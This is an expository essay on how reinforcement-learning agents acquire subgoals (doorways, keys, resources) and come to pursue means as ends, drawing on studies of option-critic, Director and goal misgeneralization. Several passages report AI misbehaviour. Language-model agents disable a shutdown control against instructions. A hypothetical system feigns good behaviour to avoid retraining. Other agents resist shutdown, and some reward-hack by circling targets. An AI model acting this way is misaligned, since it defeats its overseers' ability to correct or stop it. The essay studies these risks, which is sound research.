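The formula can make an option stop near a doorway, even though it doesn't refer to doorways. Suppose an agent on the nine-state map, with γ = 0.9, has learned an option that goes from a1 through the door to b1. The agent's goal is now b2, which is worth 1, but only the higher-level policy can take this into account. The option follows the right route as far as b4. From there, continuing to b1 and then going to b2 is worth 0.81, while choosing again and going straight to b2 is worth 0.9. The advantage is −0.09, so the option learns to stop at b4. At a1, a4 and d the advantage is zero,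 provided that the option will stop at b4.

The option therefore learns to stop at the junction beyond the door, a decision state in Goyal and colleagues' sense, where routes to different goals separate. This result depends on the goal distribution. If the goal were always b1, one option could do the whole task, and stopping on the way would have no benefit.

### Where its options stopped

Bacon and colleagues tested the method in a four-room grid, where one move in three failed and sent the agent to a random adjacent square. The options were more likely to stop near doorways than elsewhere, whether the agent had four or eight of them. Bacon and colleagues point out that they hadn't encoded this pattern, and that it agrees with the intuition that doorways are good subgoals.

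For the first 1,000 episodes, the goal was the east doorway. An agent coming from the west side has to go through another doorway to get there, so doorways would stand out in this task even if they were useless for any other. The west doorway, which joins the two rooms on the west side, would be a better test because few good routes to the goal use it. With a single goal, there was also no reason for the options to stop along the way.

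After 1,000 episodes the goal moved to a random position in the lower right room, and the agent with options recovered faster than agents with only single actions. This indicates that the options were reusable, at least for a goal in a room next to the old goal. *Diversity Enriched Option-Critic* (Kamat and Precup, 2020) repeated the experiment and also found more stops around the doorways, but it too trained the agent for 1,000 episodes with the goal in the east doorway.

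In other environments, the options didn't clearly lead to a place. In the Atari submarine game Seaquest, an agent with two options used one mainly for moving up and the other for moving down. The submarine has to surface for air, so the upward option may have helped it survive, but the evidence shows only that the agent used it mainly to move up. In a pinball maze, the agent consistently used one option near the goal.

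### Options that collapse

Option-critic agents often learn options that don't end at any particular state. Kamat and Precup describe three forms of this collapse: options may shrink to single actions, one option may cover the whole task, or several may become nearly identical.

The termination gradient helps explain why options shrink. If the higher-level policy always chooses the best option, V is the highest of the options' values, so no option can have a positive advantage. Errors in the estimated values will sometimes make another option look slightly better, which makes the current option more likely to stop. The rule never makes an option less likely to stop. An agent that chooses again at every step also loses no reward, because single actions are enough to achieve the best possible reward.

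Klissarov and Precup (2021), in *Flexible Option Learning*, attribute the failure in which an option does the whole task to a different cause, a "rich-get-richer" effect. The agent improves only the option it is using, so it becomes more likely to choose that option again than one it has hardly trained. When the agent instead updated all the options it might plausibly have chosen, it learned as well as option-critic in about half as many episodes in the four-room grid, where the goal was again in a doorway.

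To counteract the shrinking, Bacon and colleagues had added a small constant, 0.01, to the advantage, A. Harb, Bacon and colleagues (2017) justified this constant in *When Waiting is not an Option*. Choosing an option takes computation, so they penalized the agent by a deliberation cost, η, whenever it switched. A then becomes A + η in the termination gradient, and an option stops only where choosing again is better by more than η. If an option continues with the same probability κ in every state, its average penalty per step is (1 − γκ)η. With γ = 0.99, this is η for an option that always stops after one step and about 0.11η for one that continues with probability 0.9.

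In the nine-state example, a deliberation cost of 0.02 would raise the advantage from zero to +0.02 at a1, a4 and d, and from −0.09 to −0.07 at b4. The option would keep running through the door and stop at the junction. With a cost of 0.1, the advantage would be positive even at b4, and the option would never learn to stop there. The cost therefore has to be high enough to outweigh errors in the estimates but low enough to allow useful stops.

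Harb and colleagues tested this in four Atari games. Without a deliberation cost, the options soon stopped at every step. In Amidar, where the player covers a grid of paths while avoiding enemies, options trained with a deliberation cost ran for long stretches and stopped only at certain intersections. This fits the nine-state example, because the agent has to decide which way to go at an intersection. But an intersection can easily have high betweenness too, so the result doesn't show which of the two properties makes the options stop there.

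At one setting (η = 0.02), the cost raised the score in all four games, including from 512 to 880 in Amidar and from 2,625 to 20,100 in Hero. Harb and colleagues also list published scores for A3C, a method without options. These were higher in three of the four games, though the test conditions differed. Results at other settings varied widely and included a score of zero in Hero.

*The Termination Critic* (Harutyunyan, Dabney and colleagues, 2019) reports a better test of option-critic, in a four-room grid where the goal changed every 20 episodes among eight locations. Only the higher-level policy could use the goal's location, as in the nine-state example. Even with a deliberation cost, the options tended to stop either everywhere or nowhere. This counts against the prediction that learners favor doorways, but not decisively, because the agent used a neural network to process images and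 may have failed for other reasons.

Harutyunyan and colleagues proposed training each option to end in as predictable a place as possible, whatever the task's reward. The stopping points then clustered in small regions, and the agent learned faster. But an option that always ends in a corner is as predictable as one that always ends in a doorway. In practice, the algorithm favours states that the agent visits often, so the tasks still influence which states it selects. Kamat and Precup instead made options stop where the options' policies differed most. They chose this rule partly because they expected it to select doorways, so its success in doing so isn't evidence that agents would adopt doorways as subgoals without it.

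### Goals that a manager sets

In a manager-worker agent, one policy sets goals and another tries to reach them. The form of the goals can limit which kinds of subgoal are possible. Many earlier manager-worker agents used map coordinates as goals, so all their subgoals were places. Director, the agent described in *Deep Hierarchical Planning from Pixels* (Hafner, Lee and colleagues, 2022), avoids this restriction because its goals can include anything it represents about a situation.

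Director learns a model of its environment from camera or screen images. The model summarises each situation as a list of 1,024 numbers, and a second network compresses this list into a code with eight entries, each of which can take eight values, giving about 17 million possible codes. Every eight steps, the manager selects a code, which the network expands into a full goal state. The worker is rewarded only for making the current situation resemble this goal. The manager receives the task's reward, plus a smaller bonus for reaching unfamiliar situations. The model can turn goal states into images, so people can see which goals the manager selects.

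In one maze, Director controlled a four-legged robot that received a reward only while it touched an object at a fixed location. The manager first chose a view of a purple wall in the middle of the maze as the goal, then the object, and then the wall behind the object, which made the robot step onto the object. Earlier in training, the manager had set more intermediate goals, but it needed fewer as the worker learned to reach more distant ones. The maze's bottlenecks stayed the same, so the decrease fits the view that subgoals compensate for an agent's limitations.

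In Crafter, a simplified survival game similar to Minecraft, the manager chose goals in which the inventory at the bottom of the screen showed wooden tools and more wood and stone. It also sent the worker to a cave to find stone and coal. At nightfall, when monsters appear, it chose as the goal a small cave or island where the worker could hide. These goals closely resemble Omohundro's examples of resource acquisition and self-protection, and nobody had specified them as subgoals.

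The goals that Director's manager sets in Crafter are weaker evidence of instrumental convergence than they appear, because the game rewards some of them directly. Crafter gives a reward of 1 the first time in each episode that the player unlocks any of 22 achievements, which include collecting wood, collecting stone and making a pickaxe. It also subtracts 0.1 for each point of health lost. The manager therefore had a direct incentive to pursue wood, tools and safety. However, only the first piece of wood in an episode earns a reward, so a request for more has to serve another purpose, such as crafting or earning the bonus for unfamiliar situations. One could test whether Director would seek safety purely as a means by removing the health penalty and checking whether the manager still sent the worker into hiding.

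Some of Director's goals in other tasks fit none of these categories. When Director controlled a walking figure, the manager set a forward-leaning pose with both feet off the ground as the goal. In another maze, the goal was the animation that plays when the agent collects the reward and moves to a random location. That goal image shows that the agent has already succeeded, so it isn't an intermediate step.

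Hafner and colleagues describe the goals from selected episodes but don't count how often each kind occurred or compare them with betweenness. The manager also has to produce a goal every eight steps, whether or not the agent needs one. The images therefore show which goals the manager selects when it has to set them, but not whether an agent would adopt subgoals if it weren't built to set them.

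### Subgoals inside sequence models

More recent work looks for subgoals in networks that have no manager. In *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning*, Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues (2025) trained networks to predict the next action of expert agents, much as a language model learns to predict the next word. The experts visited coloured locations in a set order, either moving on a grid or controlling a simulated four-legged robot. The recordings included the experts' observations and actions, but not rewards or labels showing where they were going.

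The networks nevertheless learned to represent the experts' current subgoal. On the grid, a simple classifier could identify the subgoal from a network's internal activity, and it became more accurate as the expert's behaviour gave more evidence of its destination. Kobayashi and colleagues then used these representations to control behaviour. They trained one small adjustment to the network's activity for each subgoal. By applying the adjustments in the right order, they got the network to complete subgoals in new orders and in longer sequences than it had seen in training.

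These adjustments required labels for the subgoals. In the next experiment, a second network had to discover them without labels, while the original network stayed fixed. The second network generates an adjustment and keeps applying it until an internal switch opens. The switch works much like an option's termination condition. After training, it opened almost exactly when the expert turned to a new subgoal. But when Kobayashi and colleagues trained the two networks together, the switch usually opened only once, at the beginning. This resembles the collapse in which one option takes over the whole task.

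The discovered skills helped the agent learn new tasks that gave a reward only after it completed an entire sequence correctly. The original network, acting at random at each step, succeeded about once in a million attempts, too rarely to learn from. A policy that chose among the discovered skills achieved a high success rate, while the other methods compared hadn't learned the tasks after a million episodes.

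The network recovered the subgoals of the experts it imitated, which were to reach the coloured locations. The experiment doesn't show that a network would choose such subgoals because they were useful. Nor could the experiment have produced a preference for a particular doorway, since the walls were in different places each time. A skill such as "go to blue" worked in many layouts, so it comes closer to meeting Bostrom's requirement that an instrumental goal be useful in a wide range of situations.

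### Places, tools and survival

If agents adopt subgoals because those subgoals are useful, we should be able to predict from the training tasks which ones they adopt. The table compares these predictions with the results for agents whose subgoals emerged in training.

| Agent and environment | Training tasks | Subgoals one would predict | Subgoals found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option-critic, four rooms | Reach the east doorway | That doorway, and perhaps others on the way to it | Near doorways |
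| Option-critic with a deliberation cost, four rooms | Reach one of eight changing locations | Junctions beside the doorways, if the goals are in different rooms | None: options stopped everywhere or nowhere |
| Option-critic with a deliberation cost, Amidar | Cover a grid of paths and avoid enemies | Intersections | Certain intersections |
| Director, robot maze | Reach one fixed object | Places on the way to the object | A wall in the middle of the maze, then the object |
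| Director, Crafter | Unlock achievements and keep one's health | Materials, tools and shelter | Wood, stone, tools and hiding places |
| Next-action predictor, coloured locations | Imitate experts who visit colours in order | The colours, wherever they are | The colours |

The results agree with the predictions except in the second row. Most of the subgoals are places, largely because of the tasks. An agent that learns only to navigate has nothing to collect and usually nothing that can destroy it. Resources and survival appear as subgoals in Crafter, which contains materials and monsters. The results are therefore poor evidence about whether agents in general prefer places to resources.

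The predictions also don't settle the main question, because in most of these environments the subgoals are useful for only one goal or a narrow set of goals. Only the experiment in the second row tests a doorway with changing goals on a fixed map, and the agent failed. A stronger experiment would keep the map fixed and train separate agents on different goal distributions, for example one in which one trip in ten crosses between two rooms and another in which nine in ten do. If the stops moved towards the doorway as crossings became more common, that would be good evidence that agents learn the doorway as a subgoal because it is useful for many goals.

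The equivalent test for tools would use an environment where a key opens several areas and neither the key nor the doors carry any reward. Ji and colleagues' key-fetching agent doesn't provide this test, because its reward was empowerment.

Director's Pin Pad tasks meet part of this requirement. The agent has to step on coloured pads in the right order and is rewarded only for completing the sequence. A display records which pads the agent has activated, so it keeps each activation when it moves on, as it would a possession. Director learned the correct sequence even with six pads, while a standard exploration method without a hierarchy failed completely. This success doesn't show that the manager set each pad as a goal, because any agent that completes the sequence has to step on them all. The order was also fixed within each task, so a pad was useful only for that one goal.

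### Measurements on language-model agents

The evidence about survival and resources from language-model agents concerns their behaviour during a task, not skills that experimenters saw emerge in training. In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) gave ten models seven computer tasks, such as saving a machine-learning run before a cost-control system ended it. Each task had an official procedure and a shortcut that the instructions usually prohibited, such as disabling the shutdown control. The agents took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs (5.1%), and two Gemini models accounted for about two thirds of these cases. Blocking the official procedure raised the rate by 15.7 percentage points, whereas stressing that success was critical had no comparable effect. With the official procedure blocked, the shortcut was the only way to complete the task, like the single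 door between two rooms, so this result fits a bottleneck on the way to one goal better than a general drive for survival or resources. The prompt supplied the final goal but didn't suggest the shortcut. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues scored the agents' actions without attributing a cause, so the agents may have planned the shortcut in text as they worked or relied on habits learned in training.

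*Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026) measured what models write rather than what they do. It tested the language model OLMo-3 on InstrumentalEval, a set of 76 tasks, and another model judged whether the answers expressed reasoning associated with aims such as evading shutdown or running copies of itself. The prompts set up situations in which such aims would be relevant, so the subgoals appear in text the prompts elicited. The paper cautions that a high score wouldn't establish that the model has a corresponding internal goal, or that the behaviour would persist in other contexts. Establishing an internal goal would require looking inside the model, as Kobayashi and colleagues did with much smaller networks.

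## Can a subgoal become something the agent pursues for its own sake?

When a designer trains a skill to reach a subgoal, that subgoal is already an end in itself for the skill. A skill trained to reach a door, for example, earns the same subgoal reward whether the agent then waters a plant or does nothing. The controller, the higher-level policy that decides when to use the skill, learns from the task's reward, so it treats the door only as a means. The agent's behaviour doesn't reveal this difference until the environment changes and the door no longer leads to the goal.

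### A door that leads nowhere

The extra passage in the nine-state map runs from a4 through e and f to b4 and is one step longer than the door. The agent starts at a1, the goal at b2 is worth 1, and γ is 0.9. The controller has one skill that goes to the door and stops, and another that goes to e and stops. The route through the door is worth 0.656 and the route through the passage 0.590, so the controller uses the door skill.

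Now a builder walls up the far side of the door, which makes d a dead end. The door skill still gets from a1 to d in two moves and collects its subgoal reward there, so its value estimate at a1, 0.81, is still correct. Such skills change in response to prediction errors, and there are none here, so further practice won't correct the skill. If the builder had walled up the near side instead, the skill would have stopped earning its reward and would have changed. A skill can therefore learn about obstacles on the way to its subgoal, but not about changes beyond it.

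The controller eventually stops choosing the door skill. Suppose the agent turns back at the wall and uses the passage, so that the trip takes seven moves and is worth only 0.478. If the controller moves its estimate of the door skill's value a tenth of the way towards this result after each trip, the estimate falls from 0.656 to 0.583 in five trips. This is below the passage's value of 0.590, so the controller switches to the passage. A controller that plans with a map could switch after one visit by deleting the link from d to b4. A controller that had never found the passage would have to explore, which could take much longer.

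The door skill would still go to the dead end if the controller selected it again. This does little harm, because the skill stops at the door and its subgoal reward doesn't count towards the controller's reward.

### Rewarding the whole agent for a subgoal

Suppose a designer tries to speed up learning by giving the whole agent a reward of x for each step it spends in the doorway. The door is open again, and reaching b2 ends the episode. With γ = 0.9, an agent in the doorway can go on to b2, which is worth 0.81, or stay forever, which is worth 9x. If x is more than 0.09, it will stay. At γ = 0.99 the threshold falls to about 0.01, because the agent discounts later rewards less and a small reward repeated forever adds up to more.

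Agents have behaved this way in practice. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) describes a boat-racing game in which the designers rewarded an agent for hitting targets along the course. The agent learned to drive in circles and hit the same targets repeatedly without finishing a lap. Another agent, rewarded for steering a bicycle closer to a goal, learned to circle it. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto had warned in their 1998 textbook that an agent rewarded for subgoals might achieve them without achieving the real goal.

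Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell published a safe way to reward progress in 1999. The designer assigns a number Φ to each state and gives the agent a bonus of γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) for moving from s to s′, where γ is the discount factor. If Φ is 1 at the door and 0 elsewhere, and γ is 0.9, the agent gains 0.9 when it enters the doorway, loses 0.1 for each step it stays and loses 1 when it leaves. After discounting, these amounts cancel exactly, however long the agent stays, so the bonus can guide learning without making the doorway worth visiting for its own sake.

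### How a small confusion becomes a large one

The designer in the doorway example chose to reward a subgoal. Marklund and colleagues show that the same problem can arise by accident when a reward function that should reward only what people want also slightly rewards what they expect to lead to it.

In their model, r is the true reward and r̂ is a proxy, the reward function that the agent actually optimises. The agent's score is its average reward per step over an unlimited time. V\* is the relative value of a state, meaning how much more or less total reward the agent can expect by starting there, compared with earning the optimal average at every step. A proxy conflates reward and value if, for some constants k and c > 0,

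c r̂ + k = (1 − β) r + β V\*

The degree of conflation, β, is greater than 0 and at most 1. The constants only shift and rescale the proxy, so they don't change which policy is best. At β = 1, the proxy rewards each state only for what it leads to.

The main example has three states and two actions, "move" and "stay":

| State | True reward | Result of "move" | Can the agent stay? |
|---|---|---|---|
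| Common state | 0 | Reaches the instrumental goal with a small probability ε | Yes |
| Instrumental goal | −1 | Reaches the terminal goal | Yes |
| Terminal goal | M, a large number | Returns to the common state | No |

The best policy is to always move. If M = 20 and ε = 1/15, the agent spends an average of 15 of every 17 steps in the common state and one in each of the other two. Its average reward is (20 − 1)/17, or about 1.12. The worst policy is to go to the instrumental goal and stay there, which gives an average reward of −1.

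With these numbers, always moving is still the best policy under the proxy when β = 0.1. When β = 0.15, staying at the instrumental goal earns a proxy reward of about 1.66 per step (with c = 1 and k chosen so that the common state's proxy reward is 0), while a full cycle averages 1.26. An agent that optimises the proxy therefore stays at the instrumental goal and gets the worst possible true reward. The best policy under the proxy switches at β ≈ 0.126, or at about 0.011 if M = 1,000 and ε = 1/100. Marklund and colleagues prove that any fixed degree of conflation, however small, leads to this result if M is large enough and ε small enough.

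As in the doorway example, this happens because the terminal goal gives a large reward only occasionally, while the agent can collect a small proxy reward at the instrumental goal on every step.

This kind of proxy can come from a standard way of learning rewards from people. A person watches two short clips of behaviour and chooses the better one. The method then fits a reward function as if the person had compared only the total reward within each clip. But people also consider what is likely to happen next. If one clip ends with the agent holding a key, a person may prefer it because the key will open a chest. Marklund and colleagues analyse the case where a person compares single moves from the same state and correctly judges the value of each resulting state. If the comparisons connect all the states and there is unlimited data, the learned reward equals V\* plus a constant, so β = 1.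 In the three-state example with ε = 1/15, the agent then stays at the instrumental goal whenever M is above about 1.08. With longer clips, the learned reward is a mixture of reward and value.

### Which environments are most exposed?

Marklund and colleagues identify two conditions that make an environment sensitive to conflation. Some states have high reward but the agent can't visit them often, and other states have low reward but high value, and the agent can visit them as often as it likes.

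The Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* meets both conditions. The player must cross a ladder to get a key and complete the level, which ends the game. In a 2018 experiment by Borja Ibarz and colleagues, an agent trained with a learned reward function climbed to the top rung and stayed there. Marklund and colleagues also imagine an AI therapist for people with obsessive compulsive disorder. Treatment involves resisting a compulsion for a minute, then for longer and longer periods. If the system has learned to value short periods of resistance for their own sake, it could keep a patient at that stage indefinitely, because a cured patient would leave and provide no more reward.

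The theorem covers only the three-state example, and Marklund and colleagues expect their definition of conflation to be too strict for most real reward functions. The game and therapist examples therefore illustrate the two conditions but do not test the theorem.

The instrumental goal in the three-state example is a bottleneck because the agent can reach the terminal goal only through it. But the states form a ring, so each one lies on the route between the other two, and all three have the same betweenness. The agent can get trapped only because it can stay at the instrumental goal. If the agent had to move on after one step, the proxy reward would only encourage it to complete the cycle.

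A bypass wouldn't remove the trap either. Suppose the agent could also try to go straight from the common state to the terminal goal, again succeeding with probability ε at each step, and that the proxy reward is correct except at the instrumental goal, where it is M/20. For any ε below 1/19, the agent would still get the most proxy reward by staying at the instrumental goal, even though it no longer needs to go there to reach the terminal goal.

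Bottlenecks make the initial mistake more likely. A doorway has high value for every goal on the other side, so a designer or a person comparing clips has reason to favour it in many tasks. An agent can also usually stop in a doorway or come back to it, which meets part of the second condition. Whether the mistake matters depends on the goal. If the agent could stay at b2 and collect a reward of 1 on every step, the reward needed to keep it in the doorway would rise from 0.09 to 0.9.

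### Keys and chests

An agent can overvalue a subgoal even when its reward function is correct. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) demonstrated this in a maze game with keys and chests, an idea Matthew Barnett suggested in 2019. The agent earned a reward for each chest it opened and nothing for picking up keys. Opening a chest used up one key.

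The training levels had twice as many chests as keys. Every key the agent found could open another chest, so collecting keys was a good strategy. The test levels had twice as many keys as chests, so half the keys were useless. The agent trained for 200 million steps on 100,000 randomly generated levels, none of which appeared in the test.

On the test levels, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. Occasionally it spent the rest of an episode trying to reach the keys in its inventory, which the game displayed in a corner of the screen. Its average reward was much lower than in training. Langosco and colleagues describe its goal as collecting as many keys as possible while sometimes visiting chests. They suggest it may have learned this goal because keys provided more frequent feedback than chests.

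Keys are a bottleneck because the agent needs one to open any chest, and they were scarce in training, so each one was worth having. Unlike a doorway, a key stays with the agent, so the agent can collect too many. This makes keys more like money than anything on the nine-state map is.

It is less clear that the agent valued keys as an end. It kept collecting them when they were no longer useful, which is a reasonable test of a final goal. But a habit of picking up any nearby key would produce much the same behaviour, and training did little to discourage that habit because, with a discount factor of 0.999, a 20-step detour reduces the value of the next chest by only 2%.

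Another experiment in the same paper suggests that the question may not have a single answer, because two parts of the same agent can learn different substitutes for the intended goal. In the platform game CoinRun, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level during training. When Langosco and colleagues moved it, the agent usually ignored the coin and ran to the end. They then made the end wall passable. The critic, the part of the agent that estimates values, gave the highest values to positions just before the wall, but the actor, which chooses the moves, took the agent straight through the wall all 114 times the agent got there.

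Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, rebuilt the keys-and-chests game on a 13 × 13 grid. Most training levels had 3 keys and 10 chests, while the test levels had 10 keys and 3 chests. The researchers also included levels like the test ones in training, at rates from one in 100,000 to one in ten. With ordinary training, the agent kept collecting too many keys until about one in ten training levels had more keys than chests.

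A theorem in the same paper helps explain why a few such levels may not be enough. Suppose the return in each level lies between 0 and 1, and 1% of training levels distinguish the right goal from the wrong one. A policy that pursues the wrong goal perfectly loses at most 0.01 on average. If training stops once the agent's average return is within 0.01 of the best possible, the agent can end up with this policy.

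### The argument that agents internalise useful subgoals

Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022) argue in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* that much more capable systems could also come to pursue useful subgoals for their own sake. They expect such systems to plan towards goals represented in the systems' own networks. Other things being equal, they think training is more likely to produce goals that correlate more consistently with reward. Many real-world tasks require resources, so training on these tasks could repeatedly reinforce the goal of acquiring resources.

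The correlation doesn't have to be perfect. A system might learn to seek resources in general, with narrow exceptions for the few tasks where this doesn't help. Resources are also among the convergent instrumental goals, which Ngo and colleagues note is no coincidence. Whatever helps with many training tasks will probably help with many later tasks, for roughly the same reasons.

This argument applies much more to keeping a battery charged than to reaching a particular doorway, which is correlated with reward in only one building. If Ngo and colleagues are right, the subgoals an agent is most likely to pursue for their own sake are those that meet both of Bostrom's conditions: they are useful for many goals and in many situations.

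The weak point is the step from a subgoal being correlated with reward to the agent pursuing it for its own sake. An agent that works out in each task that it needs money will earn as much reward as one that always wants money, so reward alone can't determine which one training produces. Ngo and colleagues argue that training tends to favour simple goals. Limited computation may be another reason, since an agent that always wants keys doesn't have to work out each time why they are useful. Satinder Singh and others observed in a 2010 paper, which Langosco and colleagues cite, that agents with limited experience or computation often earn more of the true reward when they are trained on a proxy.

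Ngo and colleagues present their argument as a conjecture about future systems and leave open how far existing networks plan towards internal goals. Their evidence includes the keys-and-chests experiment, which supports the idea that training can reinforce a means until the agent pursues it to excess. The experiment doesn't show that the same will happen in a system that can reason about why it wants the keys.

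### Can the controller drop a useless subgoal?

One reply is that a capable agent would detect when a subgoal stops being useful. The controller in the doorway example did so after five trips. Director's manager also set fewer intermediate goals as its worker improved, which suggests that a controller can drop subgoals it no longer needs.

*Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a more direct safeguard for agents that plan by proposing targets. A learned estimator evaluates each target before the agent pursues it and can reject those that reflect the wrong goal. But the estimator has to predict whether and how the agent would reach the target, and these predictions can be wrong in unfamiliar situations. The paper argues for this safeguard when discussing how its method relates to the work by Langosco and colleagues, rather than testing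 it on a task like keys and chests.

The reply also depends on the agent keeping means and ends separate. The keys-and-chests agent was a single network, with no separate key-collecting skill that a controller could stop using. Adding a controller wouldn't necessarily have helped, because it would have trained on the same levels and could have learned to choose that skill too often.

### Can varied training separate means from ends?

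The second reply is that an agent will learn the difference if its training includes situations where the means is useless. The evidence for this is stronger. In CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level could then find coins anywhere in the level. In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent learned to pursue the coin correctly after it continued learning in levels where the coin had moved, even without reward information in those levels.

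The amount of variety needed depends on the task. It was about 10% of levels for keys and chests, but about 1% for another game that Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested, in which a mouse had to learn to pursue cheese instead of the dish it usually came on. Designers of more complicated systems may not know which subgoals are likely to become ends, so they may not know which situations to add.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues therefore tested methods that look for such situations automatically by selecting levels with high regret, the difference between the best possible return and the return the agent gets. An agent that wastes time on surplus keys has high regret in levels with few chests, so these methods train it on more of those levels. If training could keep the worst-case regret close to its minimum, the agent would perform nearly as well as possible on any mixture of the available levels.

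The results depended on how well the program could estimate regret. When it could calculate the best possible return exactly, the most flexible method prevented the problem even when only one training level in 100,000 had more keys than chests. When it had to rely on the best return the agent had achieved so far, the same method did worse than ordinary training. An agent seldom does well by chance in a level with few chests, so the program underestimated how much better the agent could have done. All these methods also need a reliable reward in the unusual levels.

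The timing of the variety may matter. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to find coloured shapes in mazes. Most learned to pursue one object for three million steps, then a second for three million more. Afterwards, they still valued the first object's colour and shape, even when the second object had neither. If the two objects shared a feature, the agents valued that feature more strongly and learned to value the second object's new feature much less. This evidence is indirect because colours and shapes aren't subgoals, but it suggests that an agent that first learns to collect keys when they are scarce might keep some of that preference after further training.

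Ngo and colleagues raise another difficulty with correcting an agent's goals late. A system that understood its own training might behave well to avoid being changed, and the reward it earned would then reinforce the goal it was protecting. Correction can also come too late without any such strategy. They mention an agent that was rewarded for cutting down trees. It continued to learn as it did so, but it had cut them all down before it learned to leave some to regrow.

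Varied training is also harder to arrange for some subgoals than for others. A designer can easily create errands that don't require a door, or levels with too many keys, but tasks in which staying in operation doesn't help are harder to find. The obvious candidate is a task in which the agent is supposed to shut down, but Marklund and colleagues point out that if the reward function also gave some credit for steps towards shutdown, the agent might keep running so that it could take more of them.
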